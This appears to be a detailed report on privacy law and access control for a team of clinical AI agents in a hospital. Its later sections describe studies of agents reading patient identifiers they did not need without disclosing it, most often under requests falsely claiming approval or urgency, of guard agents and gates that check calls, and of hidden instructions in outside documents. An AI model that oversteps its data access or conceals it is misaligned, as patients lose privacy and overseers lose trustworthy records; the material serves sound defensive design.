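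Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing. A vendor does this when it reuses prompts to train its own product without the hospital's instruction. If the hospital and vendor decide together to use a patient's case to build a better model, they are probably joint controllers. Article 26 then requires them to agree who does what and to tell patients the essence of the arrangement.

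Calling the reused data anonymous may not help. In September 2026, Italy's authority fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, a health data company, €7 million (Europrivacy, 2026, which republishes EDPB news). IQVIA maintained that its records on about one million patients of 800 family doctors were anonymous. But each patient had a persistent identifier, and the authority found that combining it with birth year, sex, diagnoses and prescriptions made it possible to single people out. A vendor that stores prompts under a stable case number would face the same objection.

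### Why consent is usually the wrong basis

Under the GDPR, processing health data requires two legal grounds, one from Article 6 and one from Article 9. For a public hospital, the first is normally its public task, Article 6(1)(e). The second is Article 9(2)(h), which permits processing necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional.

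Under Article 9(3), the data must be processed by a professional bound by secrecy, under such a professional's responsibility, or by someone else with a comparable legal duty of secrecy. A program can't owe such a duty, so the hospital should be able to name the clinician responsible for each agent's work and should check that the vendor's staff are also bound. An ordinary confidentiality clause satisfies Article 28, but it is less certain to satisfy Article 9(3) by itself.

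Consent is a poor basis for processing the man's data, although it looks more respectful and doctors do need his consent to treat him. Consent to data processing must be freely given, and he must be able to withdraw it at any time. A feverish patient who needs antibiotics tonight is in a poor position to refuse, and the hospital has to keep a record of his care whatever he later decides. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reaches a similar view in *Data protection and privacy risks*. It says explicit consent may be hard to achieve with agents unless people have a genuine choice, and that complex data flows make withdrawal harder to carry out.

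An organisation that replaces a member of staff with an agent doesn't automatically need a new legal basis. In the AEPD's example, an agent takes over travel booking from an office worker. The processing is the same if the agent works inside the same organisation and consults the same services. Anything the agent adds, such as a lasting memory of past cases, needs its own justification.

### What one agent may tell another

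The GDPR's data minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, it has no exception for treatment.

For a team of agents, it is hard to decide what counts as "the purpose". If it is "treating this patient", the agents can share almost anything in the chart. The AEPD rules out that reading by applying minimisation to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole. In its example of an agent that answers email, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

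By that test, the treatment agent's operation is choosing an antibiotic, so an objection that mentions the methadone is excessive, even if the agent's model runs inside the hospital. HIPAA's rules on internal use are much less clear about that case.

The principle also requires data to be adequate, meaning that an agent must have enough for its task. A medication agent that can't see that the man takes methadone will approve azithromycin, so cutting its access would break the principle as well as endanger him. The ICO accepts that too little data limits what agents can do, but it rules out giving them information just because it might be useful one day. Some of the people it consulted had argued for wide access from the start, saying that agents perform better with more context.

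The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) prohibits collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The findings in shared memory were collected to treat pneumonia. If an agent later searches them for drug trial candidates, that is a new purpose, and the hospital must justify it separately.

Article 25 requires these principles to be built into the system's design. By default, the system may process only the data each purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can access them. A prompt telling the agent to "share only what is relevant" is weak evidence of compliance, because the agent may not follow it. A message format with no field for the dose is much stronger evidence. The AEPD also recommends filtering the data passed between an agent's steps, possibly with a small language model that removes or flags unnecessary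 data.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. A hospital's agent system needs one because Article 35(3) lists large-scale processing of health data among the cases that require it. The AEPD doesn't think every use of agents needs an assessment. The Italian authority's findings included IQVIA's failure to carry one out.

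The assessment must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. In the description, an auditor should find a line for each kind of message, with its sender, recipient, fields and purpose, and where the recipient's model runs. A summary such as "agents exchange clinical information" is too vague. If a high risk remains after the measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the authority before the processing starts.

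For a first look at the risks, the AEPD borrows the "rule of 2" from computer security, which says an agent shouldn't take in unchecked content, read sensitive data and act automatically all at once without supervision. The medication agent does all three, since it reads a document from an outside clinic that could contain hidden instructions, has access to most of the chart, and sends objections without asking anyone. The hospital could accept the programme's record only as verified fields (drug, dose, date), or have a person approve what the agent sends after reading free text. The AEPD presents the rule as a bare minimum, since an agent can satisfy it and still share too much.

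### Does the physician's signature take the system outside Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. EU guidelines from 2017 count decisions about access to health services as significant. Hospital admission surely qualifies, but the choice between two suitable antibiotics may not.

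Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing matters because Article 22(4) restricts such decisions when they use health data. They are lawful only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital can't rely on Article 9(2)(h), its legal ground for everything else. If the system falls within Article 22, the hospital must therefore ask a sick patient for consent unless such a law applies.

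The physician's signature keeps the system outside the rule if the physician actually reviews the decision. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An emergency physician easily meets that test if they have examined the man, read why the agents rejected azithromycin and can order it anyway, but a physician who approves forty plans an hour from a list of drug names probably doesn't.

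The EU's Court of Justice made the test harder to pass in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The analogy with medicine is imperfect because a physician sees the patient and has her own duties. Still, if a hospital's figures show that physicians almost never change the agents' plans, a court could ask whether the agents are really making the decisions.

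A signature also protects only the decisions that reach the physician. If the coordinator moves some patients down the queue without telling anyone, nobody has reviewed that decision. Leaving out human review can lead to a large fine. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about EUR 825 million over software that suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor reviews, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that some suspensions were permanent, with no human review to check for mistakes. Uber has appealed.

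A designer who minimises data carefully can therefore withhold too much from the physician. If the medication agent leaves the methadone out of its objection and the summary only repeats the objection, the physician can't judge whether the agent was right. She needs to know about the methadone and is entitled to that information, so the agent should send her its reason by a route that bypasses the outside model.

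The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. In a joint opinion of February 2026, announced in the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026), the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simplification but raised "key concerns". Lawyers should check the proposal's progress before a hospital settles its review process.

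### When the model runs abroad

Sending the treatment agent's prompt to a server outside the European Economic Area is an international transfer, which must meet the requirements in Chapter V of the GDPR as well as all the other requirements that apply. There can also be a transfer when the server is in Frankfurt, if the host's engineers read its logs from California.

The simplest way to transfer patient data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission accepts another country's protection as good enough. The decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, lost a court challenge to the framework in September 2025 and appealed, so a cautious hospital will have a fallback. The usual fallback is standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission, together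 with an assessment of whether the other country's laws would undermine them. A patient's explicit consent to the transfer is an exception for occasional cases and can't support a routine service.

If no safeguard is available, the AEPD advises redesigning the agents or choosing a different kind. In the pneumonia case, only the treatment agent would need to change.

### What regulators have said about several agents

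There is still little official guidance on agents that share data. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the document from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, as the first this detailed from a European authority. Apart from message filtering, the AEPD's main concerns about teams of agents are unnecessary subtasks and shared memory. It wants memory divided by purpose, case or user where necessary, and warns that an intruder who compromises one agent or a shared message system may compromise everything that depends on it.

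The ICO calls the problem a "compound loss of privacy". It expects this loss when agents interact across several systems rather than within one, because each organisation has its own security and approach to transparency. The hospital's three agents are mostly a single system, so the warning would apply with more force if the medication agent began negotiating with a pharmacy chain's agent and an insurer's. The ICO adds in the same document that several focused agents may be more accurate, but they make it harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions.

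The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI sets out early views, and the regulator declined to call it "guidance", according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is being prepared, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many large technology companies, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. The DPC sees significant risks in connecting agents to health data, and several companies have promised it that they won't train models on special-category data. The statement is about consumer products and doesn't discuss messages between agents. The EDPB announcements from September and October 2026 that Europrivacy republishes cover smart glasses, online platforms and fines,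 and none gives guidance on agents.

### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 sets up the European Health Data Space, a common framework for electronic health records. It gives patients two rights that directly affect AI agents.

Article 8 lets the man restrict health professionals' access to all or part of his electronic data, and providers can't see that he has done so. If he hides his methadone prescription, the medication agent receives a record that looks complete, finds no conflict and approves azithromycin. An agent in this system should therefore report only that it found no interacting drugs in the records available to it. The physician still has to ask the man what he takes. The regulation allows access to restricted data when someone's vital interests require it.

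Article 9 entitles patients to see who accessed their data through the access services for health professionals, when they did so, and which data they opened. This information must stay available for at least three years. The regulation was written for access by people and care providers, so it is unclear how access by an agent will appear. A hospital that records every agent's request under one generic account will struggle to give patients this information. Recording the agent, the task and the responsible clinician would solve this.

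The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of it applies only from 26 March 2027. These patient rights apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from 26 March 2029, and to images, test results and discharge reports from 26 March 2031.

### The AI Act's duties on data and logs

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The EU's device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial version of the three-agent system would almost certainly be high-risk.

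Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The manufacturer still needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR to collect patient records. The hospital has a smaller duty under Article 26 to ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's intended purpose.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Logging need not conflict with data minimisation, because the Act requires a record of events that helps people trace risks and monitor the system, not the full text of every message. For example, a log can leave out the dose and still show that the medication agent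 opened the drug list at 14:02 and raised a QT objection.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the pending GDPR proposal, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to devices from 2 August 2028, and to the uses that the Act lists by name, including triage of emergency patients, from 2 December 2027. A coordinator that also ranks people in the waiting room may therefore be subject to the earlier date. The Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply directly, so manufacturers should check the status of that proposal before they plan around 2028.

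### The UK adds a duty of confidence

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept strict ones for decisions based on health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on its new guidance (TechRound, 2026).

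The larger difference is that UK doctors also owe patients a duty of confidence under judge-made law, which is older than the GDPR and applies alongside it. For direct care, a clinician can rely on implied consent, because the patient expects the people treating him to share what they need. The hospital can therefore need his consent to send a message under the duty of confidence, but not under the GDPR.

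Implied consent depends on what patients reasonably expect. Most would expect a pharmacist to see the methadone dose, but few would expect a software company to receive it, even one under contract. The hospital should therefore tell patients about the model and keep the dose out of its prompts. The Caldicott Principles, which guide confidentiality in the health service, call for using the minimum necessary information and giving access only to those who need it. They also state that the duty to share information for a patient's care can matter as much as the duty to protect confidentiality.

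### Ontario and Quebec

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) relies on consent, unlike the GDPR's rules for care. A hospital may assume a patient's implied consent to share information for his treatment unless it knows he has refused. The providers covered by this assumption are commonly called the "circle of care".

PHIPA uses the word "agent" for any person who handles health information on the hospital's behalf. An AI agent doesn't qualify because it isn't a person, but the company behind it can be an agent. In that case, sending the company a prompt counts as the hospital's own use of the information, whereas HIPAA treats it as a disclosure. This gives the hospital little extra freedom, because it remains responsible for what the company does and PHIPA forbids using more information than is reasonably necessary, with no general exception for treatment.

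The man may also instruct the treatment programme not to share his methadone record, which Ontario clinicians call putting it in a "lockbox". If the programme thinks the hospital reasonably needs the missing information, it must tell the hospital that the record is incomplete. This is safer for a medication agent than the European rule, which hides the omission, but it also reveals that he is withholding something. An Ontario system needs to pass the warning from agent to agent, or the last one will treat an incomplete list as complete.

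Quebec's Law 25, which took effect in stages from 2022 to 2024, is closer to the GDPR but permits automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person when a decision is fully automated, explain the reasons on request and let them put their case to someone who can review it. Law 25 also requires a privacy assessment before personal information leaves Quebec, even for a server in Toronto. Since July 2024, a separate statute on health and social services information has governed the hospital's own records, while Law 25 still governs the private vendor. The health statute lets patients block particular providers from seeing their information, except when life is in danger.

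### Sharing inside the hospital for treatment

The table compares the rules for one transfer, the medication agent's reading of the man's record on the hospital's own servers.

| Law | What permits it | Limit on the amount | Can the patient block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Treatment, without signed permission | Role-based access | He can ask, but the hospital can usually refuse |
| GDPR | Public task and provision of care, under professional secrecy | What each operation needs | He can object, but not absolutely; the Health Data Space adds a right to restrict access from 2029 |
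| UK | The same GDPR grounds, plus implied consent under the duty of confidence | What each operation needs, and need-to-know | Usually, if he objects |
| Ontario | Implied consent | What is reasonably necessary | Yes, by express instruction, with exceptions for serious harm |
| Quebec | Need for the information in providing care | What is necessary for that care | Yes, for particular providers, except where life is at risk |

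## Deciding and enforcing what each agent may read

In most of these places, the law requires the hospital to limit the man's data to what each task needs, but leaves the hospital to work out what that is. That judgement is mostly clinical, so although a privacy officer can organise the work, an emergency physician and a pharmacist have to say which facts an agent needs.

For each agent and each field in the record, the hospital can ask whether any plausible value of that field would change the agent's output. If no value would, the agent doesn't need the field. If some would, the hospital should also ask whether the agent needs the value itself or only a fact that the hospital's own software can derive from it, such as "adult" in place of a date of birth.

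The people who set access rules have to decide what each agent may read before anyone knows what is in the chart. The medication agent needs every patient's list of medicines, because nobody can tell which lists contain methadone without reading them. The rules therefore grant access by kind of data, which will sometimes give an agent a fact that turns out not to matter.

### Sixteen fields and three agents

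This is a first draft for an adult with suspected pneumonia, and the clinicians would correct it for their own hospital.

| Field | Diagnosis agent | Treatment agent | Medication agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, phone and insurance numbers | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Date of birth | Derived: age in years | Derived: adult | Derived: age in years |
| Sex | Needed | Derived: whether pregnancy is possible | Needed (normal QT limits differ) |
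| Symptoms and when they began | Needed | Derived: severity | Derived: any fainting or palpitations |
| Vital signs | Needed | Derived: severity | Not needed |
| Chest X-ray report | Needed | Derived: pneumonia, with or without complications | Not needed |
| Kidney function | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Potassium and magnesium | Not needed | Not needed | Needed (low levels add to QT risk) |
| Liver tests | Not needed | Derived: any antibiotic to avoid | Needed |
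| Drug allergies | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | Needed (he has chest pain) | Derived: avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval | Needed |
| Conditions that weaken immunity, such as HIV | Needed | Derived: usual or broader antibiotics | Not needed |
| Past cultures and recent antibiotics | Not needed | Needed (resistant bacteria) | Not needed |
| Methadone, with dose | Derived: takes a medicine that can slow breathing | Derived: avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval | Needed |
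| Other current medicines | Derived: any that slow breathing or weaken immunity | Derived: drugs to avoid | Needed |
| Attendance and counselling records from the treatment programme | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

No agent needs the patient's name, because the coordinator can use a case number to attach each result to the right chart. The treatment agent gets mostly derived facts, which is appropriate because its model is the only one outside the hospital.

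A system on the hospital's side has to work out the derived facts. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* describes a similar arrangement for people, in which patients close off sensitive parts of the record but decision-support software still scans all of it for drug interactions. In the pneumonia case, a program could look up each medicine in a drug table and set flags such as "lengthens QT" or "slows breathing". If the table is out of date, the flag will be wrong, and the agent that receives it cannot check it.

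Derived facts also lose detail. An agent that receives only "avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval" can't weigh keeping azithromycin and ordering more ECGs, so the physician makes that choice.

### The methadone row

The treatment agent's cell is easier to fill in because the agent needs only the instruction about the QT interval. An outsider might still guess the cause behind that instruction, a problem covered in the later section on filtering messages.

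Deciding what the diagnosis agent may read is harder. Methadone can slow breathing, and a drowsy patient is more likely to inhale saliva or food, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia usually makes people breathe faster, so twelve breaths a minute in a feverish man with low oxygen should cause concern. An agent that doesn't know about the opioid may find that rate reassuring. If the man misses a dose while waiting for a bed, the agent could also mistake the sweating and fast pulse of withdrawal for a worsening infection.

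The flag "takes a medicine that can slow breathing" gives the diagnosis agent most of what it needs. It reveals less than the drug's name, since opioids for pain and some sedatives would set the same flag. But a doctor would want more detail, because methadone stays in the body much longer than most opioids and the danger lasts longer too. The diagnosis agent runs on the hospital's own servers, so giving it the drug's name is a smaller privacy risk than giving the name to the treatment agent. A reasonable policy is to send the diagnosis agent the flag for every patient with breathing trouble, and release the name and dose if the agent asks and gives a reason.

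### The clinical objection

Many clinicians would distrust a table that sets in advance what each agent may read. Such a table can't anticipate every patient, and doctors often learn that a fact mattered only after they have seen it.

In *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*, Ivanova, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups with 28 professionals about letting patients hide parts of their records. Of 99 coded remarks about this, 55 concerned safety or the ability to treat successfully. One participant pointed out that an MAO inhibitor, an older kind of antidepressant, can kill when combined with certain painkillers. The researchers also showed the groups a chart without telling them that items had been removed. In 26 of 32 coded remarks, participants recognised that something was missing. In the other six, they didn't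 notice or weren't sure, explaining that they were used to incomplete records.

Ivanova and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tierney and colleagues, in which 63% of 24 clinicians strongly agreed that restricting the record would probably reduce the quality of their care. The clinicians still agreed that patients should be able to restrict it.

These opinions concern restricting people's access to information, but some experiments have measured the effect of restricting a model's. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B's diagnoses on 469 written cases, hiding one category of information at a time. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. These losses are a strong argument for the generous first column of the table. The team also hid social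 history and past medical history, the two categories closest to the methadone, and neither caused one of the four largest losses. However, an average over 469 cases is weak evidence about the rare patient whose breathlessness comes from an opioid.

Such cases may also exaggerate the value of each detail. They came from a medical journal's quiz and from exam-style question sets, whose writers knew the answer when they chose what to include. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) finds that models diagnose much more easily from benchmark text than from the structured data available when a patient arrives. In an exploratory analysis of 1,053 emergency cases, adding vital signs at triage and history from before admission to the patient's main complaint produced a gain of only 0.2 points (interval −2.2 to 2.8). The history may add little at that stage, or the models may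 have been unable to use it.

Minimising what agents read can also make their answers more accurate. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real, de-identified records. A full record averaged about 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, but 80% of the questions needed two entries or fewer. Agents answered more questions correctly when a smaller share of what they retrieved was irrelevant, even among questions for which they had found every entry they needed.

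The same benchmark also includes searches that were too narrow. One agent looked for a patient's breathing rate under the standard code, but the hospital had stored it under a local one, so the agent reported that no such measurement existed. These were 2025 models, and the best setup answered only half the questions correctly, but a newer model would encounter the same mismatch between codes. Real clinical work also draws on many parts of the chart. The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) were built from real specialist consultations. They took an average of 27 tool calls each, and the available tools covered problem lists, test results, medicines, social history and notes.

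None of these experiments tested an access policy, so the evidence for any particular access table is indirect. It supports giving the diagnosis agent symptoms, tests and images freely, but it doesn't show how much sensitive history that agent should have. For sensitive history, the safest design is probably to start with narrow access and let the agent request more. Wong and colleagues' results offer some support for this design. On the journal cases, an agent that chose its follow-up questions carefully scored higher than a model that answered at once, by 23.7 points with imaging hidden and 11.5 points with laboratory results hidden.

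An agent can ask for withheld data only if it has some sign that the data exists. Most physicians interviewed for *Why Do They Need to Check Me?*, a study of online patient records, disliked letting patients block data, but they viewed a system more favorably if it showed that something was hidden, because they could then discuss it with the patient. An agent needs the same signal, such as "one medicine withheld; request if relevant".

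### Credentials and FHIR scopes

To enforce the table, the hospital has to turn it into permissions that the EHR checks. *SMART App Launch*, from HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, describes the usual method. The program receives a token, a temporary digital pass that lists its "scopes". Each scope specifies whose data the program may access, which type of FHIR resource it may use and what actions it may take.

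The scope `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` lets a program read (r) and search (s) one patient's medication orders. The prefix `user/` covers whatever the logged-in person can access, and `system/` is for programs that run without a user. A scope can also be limited to a category, such as laboratory results without other observations.

The prefix matters a great deal here. If all three agents borrow the physician's login with broad `user/` scopes, each can read everything that she can, and the table has no effect. The hospital should register each agent separately, with its own credentials:

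- The diagnosis agent gets observations, diagnostic reports and conditions.
- The medication agent gets medication orders, allergies, laboratory results and the ECG report.
- The treatment agent gets no token at all. Everything it needs arrives in messages, so it has no reason to query the EHR.

With separate credentials, the log can also show which agent opened each entry, and the hospital can shut off one agent without stopping the others. The credentials don't restrict what an agent passes on after reading an entry.

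HL7 advises against choosing wildcard scopes for convenience. A program with `patient/*.rs` can read every type of data on the server now and any type the hospital adds later. If the hospital starts storing genetic results, a pneumonia agent with that scope will be able to read them without anyone deciding that it should.

Standard scopes are too coarse to withhold only the methadone. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* sets out what US systems must support, and its version 8.0.1 requires category-level scopes for only two resource types, conditions and observations. A server may offer finer scopes for medication orders, but a hospital that relies on the standard ones must show an agent the whole medication list or none of it. This is another reason to have separate software produce the derived facts.

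They can also be too narrow in ways that are easy to miss. A medication order sometimes links to a separate entry for the drug's name instead of stating it, and the guide makes the scope for that entry optional. An agent with permission for orders alone might see that the man takes a drug daily but not which one. Agents in *FHIR-AgentBench* often failed to follow such links even when they were allowed to.

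Scopes apply in addition to the hospital's own permissions, which FHIR doesn't describe. HL7 warns that a server may report that a permitted search succeeded while leaving out entries that the hospital's permissions hide. The medication agent would then have no sign that its list was incomplete. Before launch, the hospital should use each agent's credentials to search a test chart with known contents and compare the results entry by entry.

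### Roles, attributes and purpose labels

The role-based access that HIPAA expects works for agents if each has its own role, but it can't vary access by circumstance. A "medication agent" role grants the same access at any hour, for any patient and for any task.

Attribute-based access adds those conditions. A rule can refer to properties of the requester, the data and the situation. For example, the medication agent may read medication orders if the patient is in the emergency department now, a physician has opened a case and the task is checking a prescription. *simple definition of abac and fhir* (2024), a blog post on health-record security, explains that a rule can use any attribute. A rule might, for instance, treat everything in the vital-signs category as low in sensitivity. The hospital has to keep the attributes accurate, though, because the agent still has access if nobody closes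 the case when the man goes home.

Other rules depend on labels attached to the data. HL7's *Security Labels*, part of the draft for the next version of FHIR, provides for several kinds:

- Purpose of use, such as treatment, payment or research.
- Confidentiality, a general level such as normal or very restricted.
- Sensitivity, a subject such as HIV or substance use.
- Handling instructions, such as "delete after use" or "do not reuse".

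The record from the methadone programme could carry the substance-use label. The EHR would then release it only to the medication agent, and only for requests whose stated purpose is treatment. This matches the table more closely than scopes can.

However, if agents fill in their own purpose labels, an agent gathering candidates for a drug trial can write "treatment" and get the record. The coordinator or the EHR should set the purpose from the task the physician opened, and the agent should not be able to change it. Handling instructions can also fail. HL7 expects labels to work best where every party has agreed beforehand to obey them, and "delete after use" has no effect if a model company's software never reads the label.

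The labels also have to be applied correctly. The blog post assigns this to a labelling service, which needs knowledge of both FHIR and medicine. For example, it would have to determine whether buprenorphine suggests addiction treatment or pain treatment in a given patient. Labels work poorly for some rules, including those that depend on who wrote an entry or when, so enforcing those rules requires checking the data itself.

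A sensitivity label can reveal the information it protects, so HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* advises protecting labels as carefully as the data under them. If the coordinator sees "one entry withheld: substance use", it has learned most of what the hospital wanted to keep from it. So when an agent is told that something is missing, "One medicine withheld" is safer than a message that names the category.

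### Tools that open one chart

An agent reaches the EHR through tools, and the design of those tools can also limit what it reads. In Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that audit hospital records, the main tools work on one patient at a time. The agent asks for a kind of data, such as laboratory results or medicines, and the software logs every call in a form that reviewers can replay.

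For the man with pneumonia, the hospital can also have the coordinator fix the patient's identity when the case opens. The agent's tool then has no field for a patient number, so the agent can't open the chart of the man in the next bed by mistyping a number or following an instruction in a document. A SMART token limited to a single patient gives similar protection on the server.

These tools limit whose chart an agent opens more than how much of it the agent reads. Simple retrieval tools often fetch every entry of one type. When the model o4-mini used such tools in *FHIR-AgentBench*, its average precision (the share of retrieved entries needed to answer the question) was between 0.33 and 0.41. A tool that returns only the latest kidney function results exposes much less than one that returns all observations.

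Designers also tend to leave a way around access controls. Chatrath and colleagues kept a direct database query for data that the clinical tools didn't cover. They capped it, made it read-only and logged it separately, which suits research on de-identified records. In a live hospital, such an open-ended query would bypass most of the restrictions in the table, so someone should at least check which tool was missing each time it is used.

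### Facts buried in notes

All these controls work on separate fields, but much of a chart is prose. A nurse's note might read: "Cough for four days, worse at night. Missed his methadone this morning as he felt too ill to travel." The diagnosis agent needs the first sentence and arguably a version of the second, but no scope or label can separate them because FHIR permissions normally apply to the whole note. The only category-level scope HL7 recommends for documents covers clinical notes in general.

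The hospital has three imperfect choices:

- Withhold notes from the agent, at the risk of losing symptoms that nobody recorded elsewhere.
- Release the full note and accept that the agent will read whatever is in it.
- Have a separate program on the hospital's servers read the note and return set fields, such as symptoms, duration and medicines that slow breathing.

The third option is usually the best, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the extracting program still reads everything. The hospital therefore has to guard that program more closely than the agents it serves. The program will also sometimes miss a fact or put one in the wrong field. Releasing the whole text to the diagnosis agent may be more sensible for a short note from tonight's visit, but not for old notes from a psychiatric clinic.

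### Early attempts to police agents

A hospital could also write the rules into each agent's instructions and trust it to follow them, but this worked badly with the models of 2024. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a hospital test with 316 requests from physicians, nurses and general administrators. Each kind of user could see only certain databases and columns, and an agent that answered questions about intensive-care records had to refuse requests for anything else.

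With the rules in its own prompt and GPT-4 as its model, the agent correctly decided whether to allow or refuse a request in 81.0% of cases, but it answered only 3.2% of the permitted requests correctly. The researchers had chosen questions that it could answer without the rules, so the added instructions probably caused these failures.

GuardAgent was a separate agent that checked the actions of the first. It read the rules and the first agent's proposed action, wrote a short program to compare them and ran it. It decided correctly in more than 98% of cases with each of four models, without impairing the first agent's work. Writing code helped because it left less room for lenient readings of the rules. In one example, answering a nurse's question required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses had no access to the diagnosis database. A guard model that reasoned only in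 words added that database to the nurse's permitted list and let the request through.

That test is now mainly of historical interest. Its rules were a fixed list of roles and columns, which a hospital can check with ordinary software. It also covered only whether the user had permission, so an agent working for a physician with wide access could pass every check and still read far more than its task required.

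### What agents read without saying so

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) examines whether an agent opens identifying data that it has permission to read but doesn't need, and whether anyone could tell from its answer.

The study used 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the identifiers with canaries, unique made-up values that a program could search for later. The agent had three tools. One returned ten direct identifiers, including name, date of birth and social security number. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. Five of the nine tasks, including staging kidney disease and checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as confirming a patient's date of birth, required them.

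Each task came with one of four levels of instruction. The loosest was to gather everything with every tool, the second contained no privacy instruction, the third was to open identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest was a formal hospital policy that named the tool as restricted. The tool's description carried a warning at every level. The request was either plain or one of six versions that pressured the agent, for example by claiming authority, urgency or prior approval.

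In each trial, the model first decided which tools to call, then wrote its answer from what they returned. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the model had opened the identifiers but no canary appeared in its answer. They tested three models with five wordings of the prompts and two models with one wording, for a total of 374,000 trials.

The table gives the results for tasks that needed no identifiers. The first two columns of figures leave out the level at which agents were told to gather everything.

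| Model | Unnecessary calls | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |

With all four levels included, the last three models' rates of unnecessary calls ranged from 11.3% to 38.3%. These higher figures are less informative because the agents were following instructions at one level. At that level, GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls in 20.9% of trials, while even there Claude Opus 4.8 made none.

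Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unnecessary calls left no trace in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. For example, an agent that looked up a patient's passport number while answering a question about kidney disease would have no reason to mention the number in its answer.

The averages depend heavily on the pressured requests. Excluding the level that told agents to gather everything, the three models opened identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain and in 43% to 76% when it falsely claimed prior approval. All the silent access that remained under the strictest policy came from requests that tried to override the rules or claimed approval. A hospital whose physicians ask ordinary questions should see much lower rates than the table gives. In a team, though, an agent's instructions often come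 from another agent or from text that another agent has read, and Lee and colleagues didn't test either.

Opening the identifiers brought no clear benefit. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 4 without information on which agents had opened them, and average scores with and without identifiers were about the same for all three models. A small benefit remains possible, because a second scoring model's results agreed only moderately with the first's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher with identifiers under one kind of pressure, but part of that gap came from trials in which it neither opened them nor wrote a proper answer.

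When told to open identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the calls its tasks required. A hospital that counted only unnecessary access would have given the model a perfect score despite these omissions. In the pneumonia case, the equivalent mistake would be a medication agent failing to open the medication list.

### Checking a call before it runs

Lee and colleagues then put a gate between the agent and the tool. Before a proposed call runs, the gate checks whether the task needs it, without access to any identifiers. They replayed calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy, of which 1,356 were unnecessary for the task and 3,832 were necessary.

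| Gate | Silent access | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72% | All | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro checks its own calls | 0.02% | 0.89% | 1.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 checks them | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
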